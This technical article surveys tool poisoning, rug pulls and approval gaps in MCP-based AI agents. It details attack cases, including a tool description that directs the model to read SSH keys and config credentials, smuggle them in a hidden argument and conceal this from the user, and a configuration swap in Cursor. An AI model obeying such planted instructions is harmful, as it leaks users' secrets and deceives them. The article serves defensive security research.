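# Tool poisoning, rug pulls and cross-server authority escalation in AI agent tool ecosystems

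## Tool servers, tool definitions and user approval

Tool poisoning, rug pulls and cross-server authority escalation are attacks on AI agents through the outside tools they use. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that acts on the model's output, for instance by searching a mailbox or editing a file. Each of these abilities is a tool, and third parties supply much of the software behind tools. This software usually connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A model needs a description of a tool to use it, and under MCP the tool's supplier writes that description, so the supplier can add text of its choice to the model's input.

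### Origin and scale

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an assistant to work with a calendar and a database wrote a connector for each, then wrote both again for the next assistant. David Soria Parra pitched a shared protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers, a fellow engineer at Anthropic, in the summer of 2024, and the two built it over the following months (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code had adopted the protocol, and more than 10,000 public servers were active, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

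Use has since grown a great deal. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of the main MCP software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in the same month of 2025. Downloads include automated builds, so they are a poor guide to the number of people using MCP; tool calls are a better one. Claude handled more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month in early 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない*, a Japanese trade-press report on a talk by Soria Parra. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

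Counts of servers vary by source. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports just over 950 in the company's directory for Claude in July 2026. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026), a third-party tally, lists about 78,000, nearly all of them from the official MCP Registry. The tally has install figures for fewer than a third of its servers, and ten listings account for roughly 65% of the installs it records.

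### One request from start to finish

In MCP, the host is the AI application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that supplies tools. The host connects to each server through a separate component called a client, so a host with five servers runs five clients. Some servers run locally on the user's machine, and others run remotely on their operators' computers.

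Suppose a user has connected a desktop assistant to two servers, one that supplies weather forecasts and one that reads the files in a folder. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a similar example to describe the steps that follow. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. The host combines both servers' definitions in a single registry and adds them to the model's context, the text the model receives as input each time it generates output. All of this can happen before the user types anything.

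The user now asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow. The model cannot contact the weather server itself, so it produces a short structured output that names a tool, `get_forecast`, and fills in one argument, the town. The host detects this output, finds the client for that tool, and may ask the user for permission. The client then sends the server a `tools/call` request. The server runs its own code and returns a line of text, perhaps "Rain from 10 am", which the host adds to the conversation. The model runs again on the longer context and writes the answer the user reads.

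By design, the weather server receives only the name of a town in this exchange. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, states as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces this boundary. The principle limits what servers receive but does not separate what they send back. Definitions and results from the weather server enter the same context as those from the file server, and a single model uses all of it and can propose a call to any tool in the registry.

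Hosts with many servers have begun to depart from this simple pattern, mainly to save space in the model's context. The Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* gives an example in which loading every definition at the start takes about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). This falls to about 2,000 if the host gives the model a search function and loads full definitions only for the tools the task needs. The same guidance covers hosts in which the model writes a short script that calls several tools, and only the script's final output returns to the context. Both methods reduce the third-party text that reaches the model, but some still gets through because the model needs a description of any tool it uses.

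A server may change its list of tools at any time. A client that has subscribed to notices of such changes normally fetches the list again after receiving one. Under the July 2026 revision, described in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, a client may also cache the list for a while.

### What a tool definition contains

A definition for the forecast tool might look like this:

```json
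{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "title": "Weather forecast",
  "description": "Returns tomorrow's forecast for one town. Use it when the user asks about the weather.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "town": { "type": "string", "description": "Town name, without the country" }
    },
    "required": ["town"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

*Tools* (2026), the tools section of the Model Context Protocol specification, adds two optional fields to these, icons and an output schema. The protocol does not prescribe a particular user interface, so the last two columns below describe common practice, which varies between hosts.

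| Part | Purpose | What the user usually sees | What the model usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Identifies the tool in a call | The name, or the title in its place | The name |
| Title and icons | Display | Both, if the host supports them | Nothing, or the title |
| Description | What the tool does and when to use it | A summary, or the text behind a click | The full text |
| Input schema | The arguments, each with its own description | The values filled in for a call | The full schema |
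| Output schema | The shape of the result | Nothing | Depends on the host |
| Annotations | Hints about behaviour, such as "read-only" | Sometimes a label | Depends on the host |

The model is the main reader of a tool's description, although the specification calls it "human-readable". Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that the field is free text with no limits on length or content, and that agent frameworks (code libraries for building agents) copy it word for word into the context. They audited twelve frameworks and found no deliberate defence against hostile descriptions in any of them. The descriptions inside the input schema, such as the note on `town` above, enter the context the same way, as do the results of calls. A tool's description affects how the model plans, the schema affects how it fills in arguments, and a result affects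 what it does next.

A host might rely on a tool's annotations to decide whether to ask the user for approval. The server writes those too, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's request and the tool results as one sequence of tokens, without the separation between instructions and data that well-written software maintains. Developers mark the parts of this sequence with role tags, which are special markers that open, for example, the user's turn or a tool's output. The model should then give a web page or a tool result less authority than the user or the developer.

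*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these role boundaries as the intended defence against prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. The defence depends on what the model learned in training, and it can fail. The paper cites experiments in which moving an instruction from one role to another often did not change the output, and other work in which models detected injections by shallow cues such as particular words.

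Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model only predicts the next token, so the NCSC thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

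A host can tell its model to treat every web page as information and ignore any commands in it, but it cannot do the same with tool descriptions, because a description has to influence the model to be useful. "Use it when the user asks about the weather" is a third-party instruction that the model should follow. The model should also ignore a neighbouring sentence that has nothing to do with forecasts, but both sentences sit in the same field and differ only in meaning. Training can make a model much better at telling them apart, but it does not make the software enforce the distinction.

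### Approving a server and approving a call

MCP relies heavily on user consent. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, distinguishes between letting a server access a user's account, such as GitHub, and answering "yes" or "allow" to authorise an action.

A user approves a server when they install or connect it. The server can then supply tool definitions to the host. Depending on the server, approval may also let its code run on the user's machine or give it a credential for an online account. Approval is not consent to any particular action, and it does not reliably bind the server to the definitions it had at the time. The NSA observes that a connected server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new approval, and that users are often not told.

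Approval of a call is narrower. The host shows that the assistant wants to run `get_forecast` with the town set to Leeds, and the user allows or refuses it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show these inputs before sending them so that the user can catch data leaks. A careful user would refuse a forecast request with a password in the town field. But the prompt doesn't show why the model proposed the call or what the server's code will do with the input. Some hosts also offer an "always allow" button, which approves all later calls to that tool in advance.

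There is also a gap between the two approvals. When the host loads a tool definition into the context, there is no call yet to approve. The definition's text can affect the model even if nobody ever uses the tool.

It is unclear how firmly MCP requires a host to ask for user approval. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the November 2025 version, lists the principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But under the document's own conventions, "must" is binding only when capitalized, and here it is in lower case. The document does use capitals when it states that developers "SHOULD" build consent flows, and it acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. The July 2026 text on tools also uses "SHOULD" for having a human who can refuse calls. In practice, each host's developers decide. The NSA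 notes that some implementations do not support codifying approvals.

Scripts complicate approval further because one script may make dozens of calls. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance for clients, approving a script does not approve every call inside it. A host may permit a category of calls, such as creating tickets, for a single run, but it should still check each call against that permission.

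### Other channels, and the three threats

Third-party text of this kind also reaches agents by other routes. MCP servers can supply documents and prompt templates as well as tools. Agent skills, a format Anthropic published in December 2025, are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Their purpose is to have the agent follow someone else's instructions. A way of delivering skills over MCP reached beta in October 2026, according to the timeline by Soria Parra and Delimarsky. Web pages can also offer tools to an agent in the browser, in which case the tool definitions come from whatever site the agent has open. *What's New in MCP in 2026* (2026), from the newsletter Strategize Your Career, calls this "client-side Web MCP".

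The three threats differ in what the attacker controls and when. In tool poisoning, the attacker controls the text of a tool's definition, which already contains hostile instructions when the host loads it. In a rug pull, the attacker controls a tool and changes its definition or behaviour after the user has approved it. In cross-server authority escalation, the attacker controls one of several servers and, while the agent is working, causes actions that need permissions the user granted only to the other servers or to the host.

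## Tool poisoning: instructions placed in a tool's definition

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. Their first experiment is still the standard example, and later studies have reused it almost unchanged.

### The addition tool

Invariant Labs built a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool's code only returned the sum, but its input schema included an unnecessary third argument, a text called `sidenote`. The tool's description began by stating that it adds two numbers. A passage marked as important then instructed the model to read two private files and copy their contents into `sidenote`, with a warning that the tool would not work otherwise. The passage also instructed the model to explain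 the mathematics of addition without mentioning the files.

One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains the credentials for them. The other was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. The attack ran as follows:

1. The user connects the server. Cursor asks it for its tools and adds the definition to the model's context.
2. The user asks for a sum. The model chooses the addition tool and treats the file-reading as a step the tool requires.
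3. The model reads both files with Cursor's own file access.
4. The model proposes a call to the addition tool, with the two numbers and the contents of the files as arguments.
5. Cursor asks the user to approve the call. The user agrees, and the client sends everything to the server.
6. The server returns the correct sum.

The approval dialog in step 5 showed a simplified tool name and hid the arguments, and even its expanded view did not show the SSH key. The user approved what looked like a request to add two numbers. Step 3 may not require approval at all. In their paper on *MCPXKIT*, a toolkit for simulating attacks on MCP, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that agents could carry out file operations without confirmation, while running code typically required it.

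Invariant Labs presented this as a demonstration and gave no success rate. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on seven hosts in November 2025, using a nearly identical description. Some dialogs had improved slightly by then. Claude Desktop and the Visual Studio Code extension Cline displayed every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. Five of the seven hosts did not check definitions before passing them to the model.

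A server that runs on the user's machine could often read such files directly. The technique matters more for remote servers and sandboxed local ones, because they can reach the files only through the agent.

### Text that acts before any call

*Jumping the line*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the same attack "line jumping" because the model receives a tool's definition before there is any call to approve. Refusing every call to the addition tool would not keep its description out of the model's context.

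Trail of Bits demonstrated this by making up an operating system and writing in a tool's description that every command on it needed a certain prefix. The prefix was a real command that would open the user's files to everyone with an account on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other hosts in the test added the prefix to commands that the model ran through other tools.

Trail of Bits concludes that poisoned definitions can completely bypass MCP's consent requirement. This overstates what its own example shows, since the model still had to run a command, and a host that asks the user to approve each command would have shown the prefix. The firm replies that many coding hosts let users turn off these approval prompts, and that people tend to ask an assistant about things they do not know well, which makes them poor judges of an odd-looking command.

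Its conclusion fits better when the harm comes from what the model writes. Trail of Bits describes a model that puts subtle security flaws into the code it suggests, and another that leaves out warnings when it summarises alerts for an engineer. Neither needs a tool call, so the user has no call to approve. The firm presents these as scenarios and reports no tests.

Users approve a server early enough to keep a poisoned description out of the context, but they have little information on which to base that decision. Huang and colleagues note that Cline and Claude's command-line tool show descriptions on their configuration pages, where a careful user could read them. Most users will not read dozens of descriptions. Hosts that load definitions only after a search delay the problem, but the text still enters the context before the call, when the search returns it.

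### Where the instructions can sit

The description is the obvious place. Almost every tool has one: *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 2,759 descriptions among 2,766 tools on 195 servers. But the model may receive the rest of the definition too. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, a post from the security company CyberArk, tried four other places in Cursor with variants of the addition tool:

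- **An argument's data type.** Cursor rejected the tool because the schema was no longer valid.
- **The list of required arguments.** The model tried to follow the instruction, but Cursor blocked the call because it contained an unknown argument.
- **An extra field that is not part of the normal schema.** The attack worked.
- **An argument's name.** The attack worked with an innocent description, because the name itself indicated which private file the model should supply.

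Kosman reports only one outcome for each test, on one host, so the tests show what is possible but not how often it happens. Both failures came from routine format checks, which can reject text where the schema allows none but cannot evaluate the meaning of text where it is allowed.

Tool names leave an attacker less room for instructions. When Shaikh and Montaruli put a line break and a hidden comment into a tool name, the service running the models rejected the name as malformed in seven of their twelve frameworks, and an eighth framework's own check rejected it. Annotations were more useful to an attacker. In their tests, attacks through annotations succeeded in roughly a quarter of runs, about as often as attacks through descriptions.

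A server can also abuse annotations without giving the model instructions, by labelling a destructive tool as read-only so that the host runs it without asking the user. A host could require annotations, but it would then have to reject many of the available tools. In the registry sample, 58.8% of tools had no annotations, and servers annotated either all their tools or none.

Instruction-like text in a schema is not suspicious in itself. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found that 77% of argument descriptions state a constraint, such as what input the tool accepts. A poisoned argument description therefore appears among many benign ones that also tell the model what to do.

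In injection through tool results, the malicious text reaches the model only after a call, and it may come from someone other than the server's operator, such as a web page's author. Kosman gives an example in which the server itself is hostile. A calculator with a clean definition uses an error message to request a private file. The model treats this as a normal error, fetches the file through another server and tries again, and the calculator then gives the right answer. Nobody could find this attack by reading the definition, but it fails if the model never calls the calculator, whereas a poisoned definition may work even if the model never calls the tool.

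### Poisoned tools that the model never calls

In the Cursor experiment, the attacker received the files only because the model called the addition tool. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) studies what it calls implicit tool poisoning, in which the model never calls the poisoned tool. Its description leads the model to misuse a legitimate tool with more privileges.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on the tools of 45 working MCP servers, includes a simple example. A poisoned tool is disguised as a security check, and its description instructs the model to read a private key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the model reads the key with the trusted file tool, and the poisoned tool itself never runs. In another pattern, the description sets a rule that changes one value in a call the user requested, such as the recipient of an email. This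 was the most successful pattern in the benchmark, perhaps because the call itself still matches the request.

Implicit poisoning is hard to notice because the record of tool calls contains only trusted tools. Even if the host gives a newly installed tool very few permissions, the harmful call can go to an older tool that already has the permissions the attack needs. If that older tool belongs to another server, the attack is also tool shadowing. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, for example, a poisoned tool redirected email sent through a trusted server.

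Reading a key puts it into the model's context, but a further action has to send it to the attacker. *MCPTox* counts an attack as successful once the model calls the legitimate tool as the poisoned description directs, so in some cases a success means only that the model read a file.

The two studies also use "explicit" differently. For Li and colleagues, explicit poisoning means that the model calls the poisoned tool. In *MCPTox*, an explicit trigger means that the user asks for what the poisoned tool claims to offer, such as the current time. Even then, *MCPTox* counts the attack as successful only if a legitimate tool does the harm.

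Li and colleagues had language models draft these descriptions and revise them after each round of testing. This raised the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, from 48% for handwritten descriptions to 84%.

### Attacks on the choice of tool

Some attackers only want the model to choose their tool over someone else's. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied agents with large tool libraries, where a search program first retrieves the few definitions that best match the task and the model then picks one. Their method, ToolHijacker, produces a definition designed to be retrieved and then chosen. The attacker needs no access to the victim's library, search program or model and can prepare the definition using substitutes for them. GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool in 96% of tests on one dataset when the definition had been prepared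 using a Llama model.

*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a commercial motive for tool poisoning. Suppliers of paid servers compete for calls, and free servers may earn money from advertising, so a supplier profits if models favour its tools. The crude version of the attack adds a boast to the start of the tool's name or description. In tests with eight servers and five models, the models chose the altered tool every time in most settings. A subtler version uses advertising techniques, such as apparent expert endorsement, and reviewers are less likely to object to it.

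*MPMA* says its setting differs from that of earlier work because an MCP host shows the model every tool and lets it choose, without a search step. That was a fair description in May 2025, but some hosts now search for tools, so the two-step attack that Shi and colleagues studied also applies to MCP.

Whether all of this is tool poisoning is debatable. A command to use one tool and ignore the others is clearly prompt injection, but a claim that a tool is reliable and precise is closer to advertising, and honest suppliers also write descriptions that attract calls. *MPMA* classifies its attack as a special form of prompt injection, but no sharp line separates the attack from marketing.

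The damage depends on what the chosen tool does. *MalTool* (2026) treats selection as the first step of an attack and malicious code inside the tool as the second. Once the model has chosen the tool, the attacker's server receives the arguments and can run any code the attacker wants. If the code isn't malicious, the victims are competing suppliers, and perhaps users who get a worse or more expensive service.

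### Competing terms and taxonomies

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, uses "tool poisoning" for a different attack: deploying a tool that masquerades as a trusted one. In the paper's example, an attacker copies the name, description, schema and provider name of a document scanner called SecureDocs Scanner. The host lists both tools, or merges them as duplicates, and the user or the model picks the fake one. The fake tool then uploads every document it scans.

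This attack needs no instructions to the model, because the copied description can match the original word for word. The following sections use "tool poisoning" in Invariant Labs' sense, to mean instructions in a tool's definition that the model follows against the user's interests. The two senses call for different defences. A digital signature can expose the false scanner, since the attacker lacks the real provider's key, but it does not stop a supplier from signing a poisoned definition with its own key.

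Other terms vary too. Kosman uses "advanced tool poisoning" to mean injection through tool results. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) classifies poisoned metadata as "context poisoning" and reserves "prompt injection" for documents and other content that users see. In *MCPGuard*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "tool shadowing" both for rules that affect other tools and for a malicious tool with the same name as a legitimate one. Guo and colleagues complain that terminology is inconsistent across the field.

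Several groups have tried to classify the threats. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) started from the protocol's specification and kept only threats that someone had carried out, in a laboratory or in real use. *Exposed by Design* (2026) based its list on a security survey of servers on the open internet.

| Taxonomy | Size | Sorted by | Where tool poisoning falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 25 classes | Root cause and entry point | Several classes, including descriptions, schema fields and annotations |
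| Guo and colleagues | 31 attacks in 4 groups | Source of the attack | "Direct tool injection", with rug pulls and shadowing |
| Shen and colleagues | 38 threats in 5 groups | Type of remedy | "Semantic manipulation", apart from rug pulls and from injection through fetched data |
| *Exposed by Design* | 10 classes | Layer of the protocol | Among the classes that exploit natural language in definitions and results |

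How threats are classified matters most for rug pulls. Guo and colleagues group them with tool poisoning because both can work through a tool's description. Shen and colleagues separate them because the remedies differ: a host can check a poisoned definition for suspicious text, but it needs proof of integrity to detect a changed one. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), earlier taxonomies mostly sorted threats by technique and gave developers little guidance on where to put a defence. Sorting by remedy partly fixes this.

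### Whether this is ordinary prompt injection

Invariant Labs calls tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from material the model reads and not from the user's message. It exploits the same weakness in the model as other indirect injections, such as instructions hidden in web pages, so training a model to resist one kind should give some protection against the other. But poisoned definitions differ from poisoned web pages in three respects.

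The first is persistence. A web page affects the agent when the agent opens it, whereas a definition normally enters every conversation while the server stays connected, whatever the user is asking about. An instruction in the definition can therefore be written to take effect only when the user makes a particular kind of request. Injected results can also outlast a conversation, but only if the agent saves them to a memory that it reads later.

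Tool definitions and tool results also differ in their position in the context, which may make attacks less effective in a definition. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark for injection through tool results, and put them into tool descriptions. On the small model Qwen3-8b, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off. The descriptions they wrote for *MCPTox* succeeded 41.8% and 14% of the time, respectively, on the same model. *MCPTox* suggests that a tool result stands out because it is the latest text in the context, while a description is one of many and comes much earlier. The InjecAgent texts also lacked a trigger condition, which tells the model when to act.

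The experiment supports the second explanation better than the first, because it varied the wording of the texts but always placed them in descriptions. It also shows that a model's resistance to known result injections is a poor guide to its resistance to poisoned definitions, because the two attacks need different texts.

Tool definitions also have apparent authority, because hosts often place them in the system prompt, next to the developer's own instructions, and the model has to follow a description to use the tool at all. *MCPGuard* argues that models therefore treat this text as trusted guidance. But a model can learn to doubt a definition. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description when it did.

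Vendors have raised a different objection, that users choose which servers to trust. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen agent framework describes MCP servers as trusted. LangChain, which makes another framework, replied that its library should pass on exactly what a server supplies and is the wrong place for validation.

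Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a local server with full access to the user's machine, because such a server has easier ways to do harm. It is much weaker for a remote weather service. A user who connects one has agreed to send it the names of towns, and under MCP's design principles, the service should not see the rest of the conversation, but a poisoned description can make the agent send it private files.

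Defenders can check tool definitions more easily than web pages and other tool results, because a host receives the definitions before the model acts on them and they are short enough for a person or a program to inspect. The inspection remains valid only while the server keeps supplying the same text.

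## Rug pulls: tools that change after approval

In a rug pull, an attacker makes a tool malicious after the user has approved it. The name comes from cryptocurrency fraud, in which promoters attract investors and then disappear with the money. Invariant Labs applied it to MCP in the post that introduced tool poisoning. The attacker may have planned the change from the start, or may have bought or broken into a server that was harmless when the user approved it.

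### The gap between check and use

Security engineers know this kind of flaw from older software. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls it a time-of-check time-of-use race condition. A program checks a resource before using it, but the resource can change in between and invalidate the result.

In one of MITRE's examples, a program with administrator rights handles files for ordinary users. It uses a file's name to check that the user may write to the file, then uses the same name to open it. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to a protected one between the two steps, the program opens the protected file because the name now refers to it.

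An MCP host can make this mistake with an approval. Suppose a user connects a weather server:

1. On 1 June, the host fetches the server's tool list and receives a harmless definition, D0. The user reads it and approves the server. The host stores the approval under the server's name.
2. On 20 June, the operator replaces D0 with D1, whose description directs the model to add private data to forecast requests.
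3. On 21 June, the user starts a new conversation. The host fetches the list again and receives D1.
4. The host looks up the server's name, finds the approval from 1 June and adds D1 to the model's context without asking.

The user checked D0, but the host uses D1. If the user chose "always allow" for `get_forecast`, that approval now covers calls to the changed tool because its name is the same. A user who approves each call separately might still notice odd arguments.

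Bhatt and colleagues attribute the problem to both servers and clients. An operator can change a tool without telling anyone, and clients rarely fetch and verify the whole definition again before a call. If the tool's name or version number stays the same, nothing prompts the client to ask for a new approval.

An attacker may have only a fraction of a second to exploit such a gap in a file system, but in a rug pull the gap lasts as long as the host remembers the approval, and the attacker chooses when to act. MITRE's suggestion to shorten the time between check and use is little help here, and MITRE warns that it does not fix the underlying problem. Its advice to lock the resource before checking it is more useful. A host cannot lock a remote operator's server, but it can use pinning, which means keeping a copy of D0 and refusing or flagging anything different.

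*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, describes a similar problem over much shorter periods, in which agents check a file or web page and then act on a stale copy after it has changed. One combination of defences in the review reduced the rate of such flaws only from 12% to 8%.

### A changed definition

The simplest rug pull replaces a tool definition's text or schema, as in the weather example. Invariant Labs later used this variant in its WhatsApp demonstration.

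A client can detect this change because it receives both versions. It has to compare the whole definition, since any field that reaches the model can contain instructions. In March 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote that MCP clients did not alert users to changed definitions. They also described gradual drift, a series of small changes that each look harmless but together make a tool malicious. A host that compares each version only with the previous one could miss this drift, so it should also keep the version the user approved.

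The harder problem is deciding how to respond to a change, because honest developers change their tools often. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with changing servers, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest version. If a host required new approval after each change, many users would soon stop reading the prompts.

Auditors also cannot safely concentrate on servers that have changed often. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that this strategy leaves too many descriptions unchecked. It recommends tying each review to the exact content reviewed and periodically sweeping the whole registry.

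### A changed package

Many local servers are packages from a public index such as npm or PyPI. If the host's configuration names a package but no version, the program that launches the server may download the latest one. An attacker who controls the package can then publish a malicious version, which the user's machine runs at the next start or update. A later version of the postmark-mcp package, for example, began copying users' emails to an outside address. Hostile code can also arrive through a dependency while the server's own code stays the same.

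A client could detect a new version number or a different checksum for the downloaded files only if it records them. Many clients just run a command and communicate with the program it starts. They can still compare tool definitions, but this won't detect an attack that changes only the code.

Clients cannot use the official MCP Registry to find out whether a new version of a server changed what its tools do or how they are described. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026. Most list the server's packages, but none contains a tool definition because the registry's format has no place for one.

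### A changed configuration entry: CVE-2025-54136

A host starts a local server from a configuration entry that contains a name, a command and the command's arguments. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, found that Cursor tied the user's approval of a server to the entry's name alone. Anyone who could edit the entry could change the command and its arguments without triggering a new approval prompt.

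Cursor reads these entries from a file in the project's own folder, and teams often share such folders through a Git repository. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command to the shared repository.
2. The victim opens the project, and Cursor asks for approval. The victim agrees.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the name.
4. The victim synchronises the repository or reopens Cursor, which runs the new command without asking. It runs again every time the victim opens the project.

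In Check Point's demonstration, the replacement command gave the researchers remote access to the victim's machine. Cursor itself ran the command, so the attack did not depend on a language model.

The official vulnerability record, the CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10, or high severity. To exploit it, an attacker needs either write access to a repository branch that the victim uses and that contains an approved server, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. An attacker who can write files on the machine often has other ways to run code, so the shared repository is the more worrying case.

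The record classifies the flaw as command injection (CWE-78). That describes the result, but CWE-367 (time-of-check to time-of-use race condition) fits the cause better, because the user approved one command and Cursor ran another. An assessment attached to the record on 4 August 2025 listed no exploitation.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Check Point confirmed the fix through testing. Any edit to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a prompt, and the change takes effect only if the user accepts it.

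This strict comparison is simple and hard to evade, but it checks only the text of the entry. If the entry starts a package without specifying a version, the package can change while the entry stays the same. A running server can also return new tool definitions without any change to the entry.

A server's remote address can also move to a different host while its registry name stays the same. In Kraishan's census, this had happened to 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version. A client could detect the move by comparing addresses, but the protocol does not alert clients that have already installed the server. Kraishan calls these moves the closest visible equivalent of a rug pull in registry data, but an honest operator who switches hosting companies leaves the same trace, so the number does not measure attacks.

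The census also found that 40.6% of these servers had changed silently, meaning a description or an address changed while their identifiers stayed the same. The silently changed servers had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's automated code scan. This is weak evidence of malice because only 56% of the scanner's findings held up in a manual check, and careless developers may both change descriptions often and write insecure code.

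### Changed behaviour behind an unchanged definition

An operator can also change what the tool does without changing its definition. The forecast tool might start storing the towns a user asks about and selling the list. The client would send the same requests and receive the same forecasts, so it could not observe the change. If the operator instead put hostile instructions into the forecasts, the client would receive the text and could inspect it.

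Comparing definitions fails when a tool's behaviour changes but its definition does not. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares behaviour instead. It records a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs. Later it secretly picks some of these inputs, sends them again and compares the new answers with the recorded ones, after removing details that normally vary, such as timestamps.

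Chen and colleagues also tracked 59 tools on 16 published servers for eleven weeks, keeping every server's version fixed. Seven tools still changed their answers, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. Newer dependencies could explain some of these changes, and changes in outside services could explain others. They report the changes as drift, not attacks, but the results show that fixing a server's version does not guarantee that its tools will keep behaving the same way.

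In an agent test where some tools' behavior had changed but their definitions had not, ProbeID reduced the number of corrupted tasks from 15 of 16 to 9. Two changed tools always passed because none of the test inputs triggered the difference. The method also cannot detect a tool that steals data while giving the right answers. Test calls to tools that send emails or delete files may also do harm.

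Honest updates can also change what a tool call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) tested a call that asks GitHub's MCP server to create a repository and specifies only a name. Version 1.4.0 creates a private repository, but version 1.3.0 creates a public one. If a model prepares the call for the newer version and the operator then rolls the server back, the older version accepts the same call and creates a public repository. GitHub changed the tool's definition between these versions, so a client could detect the change. The paper also identifies two releases of a reference server for Git that have identical relevant definitions but different code behind them.

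### Local and remote servers

A company that runs a server locally can control when the server's code changes by installing a specific version, recording checksums for the package and its dependencies, turning off automatic updates and reviewing each new version before using it. The server's behaviour may still change if it relies on an online service or downloads instructions while running.

The operator of a remote server can change its program between two calls, and the client sees only the tool definitions and results. One customer's review may not apply to another customer, because the Model Context Protocol specification lets a server return different tool lists to users with different authorization. The specification forbids lists that vary by connection, but an operator can ignore this rule.

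Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull blurs this distinction. Users approve version 1.0 of a wallpaper tool. The provider later changes the server's code but keeps the version number, and the tool then searches the user's Documents folder for financial files. If the server were remote, the provider would have to get new code onto the user's machine or manipulate the agent to do this.

Remote servers let an operator fix a security flaw for all users at once, but they give users little control. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

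### How clients learn of changes

Until July 2026, clients relied on notices from the server to learn that its tool list had changed. *SEP-2549*, the proposal for the new caching rules, explains that these notices required long-lived connections, which many clients and servers struggled to support (McCaffrey, 2026). Clients also could not tell how long a list was likely to stay current.

The July 2026 revision requires servers to send a cache lifetime in milliseconds, `ttlMs`, with every tool list. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a client should treat a list as fresh while

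```
now < t_received + ttlMs
```

where `t_received` is the time the list arrived. After that, the client should fetch the list again the next time it needs it. A second field, `cacheScope`, controls sharing. "Public" lets a shared gateway store the list and give it to any user, while "private" limits reuse to the same authorization.

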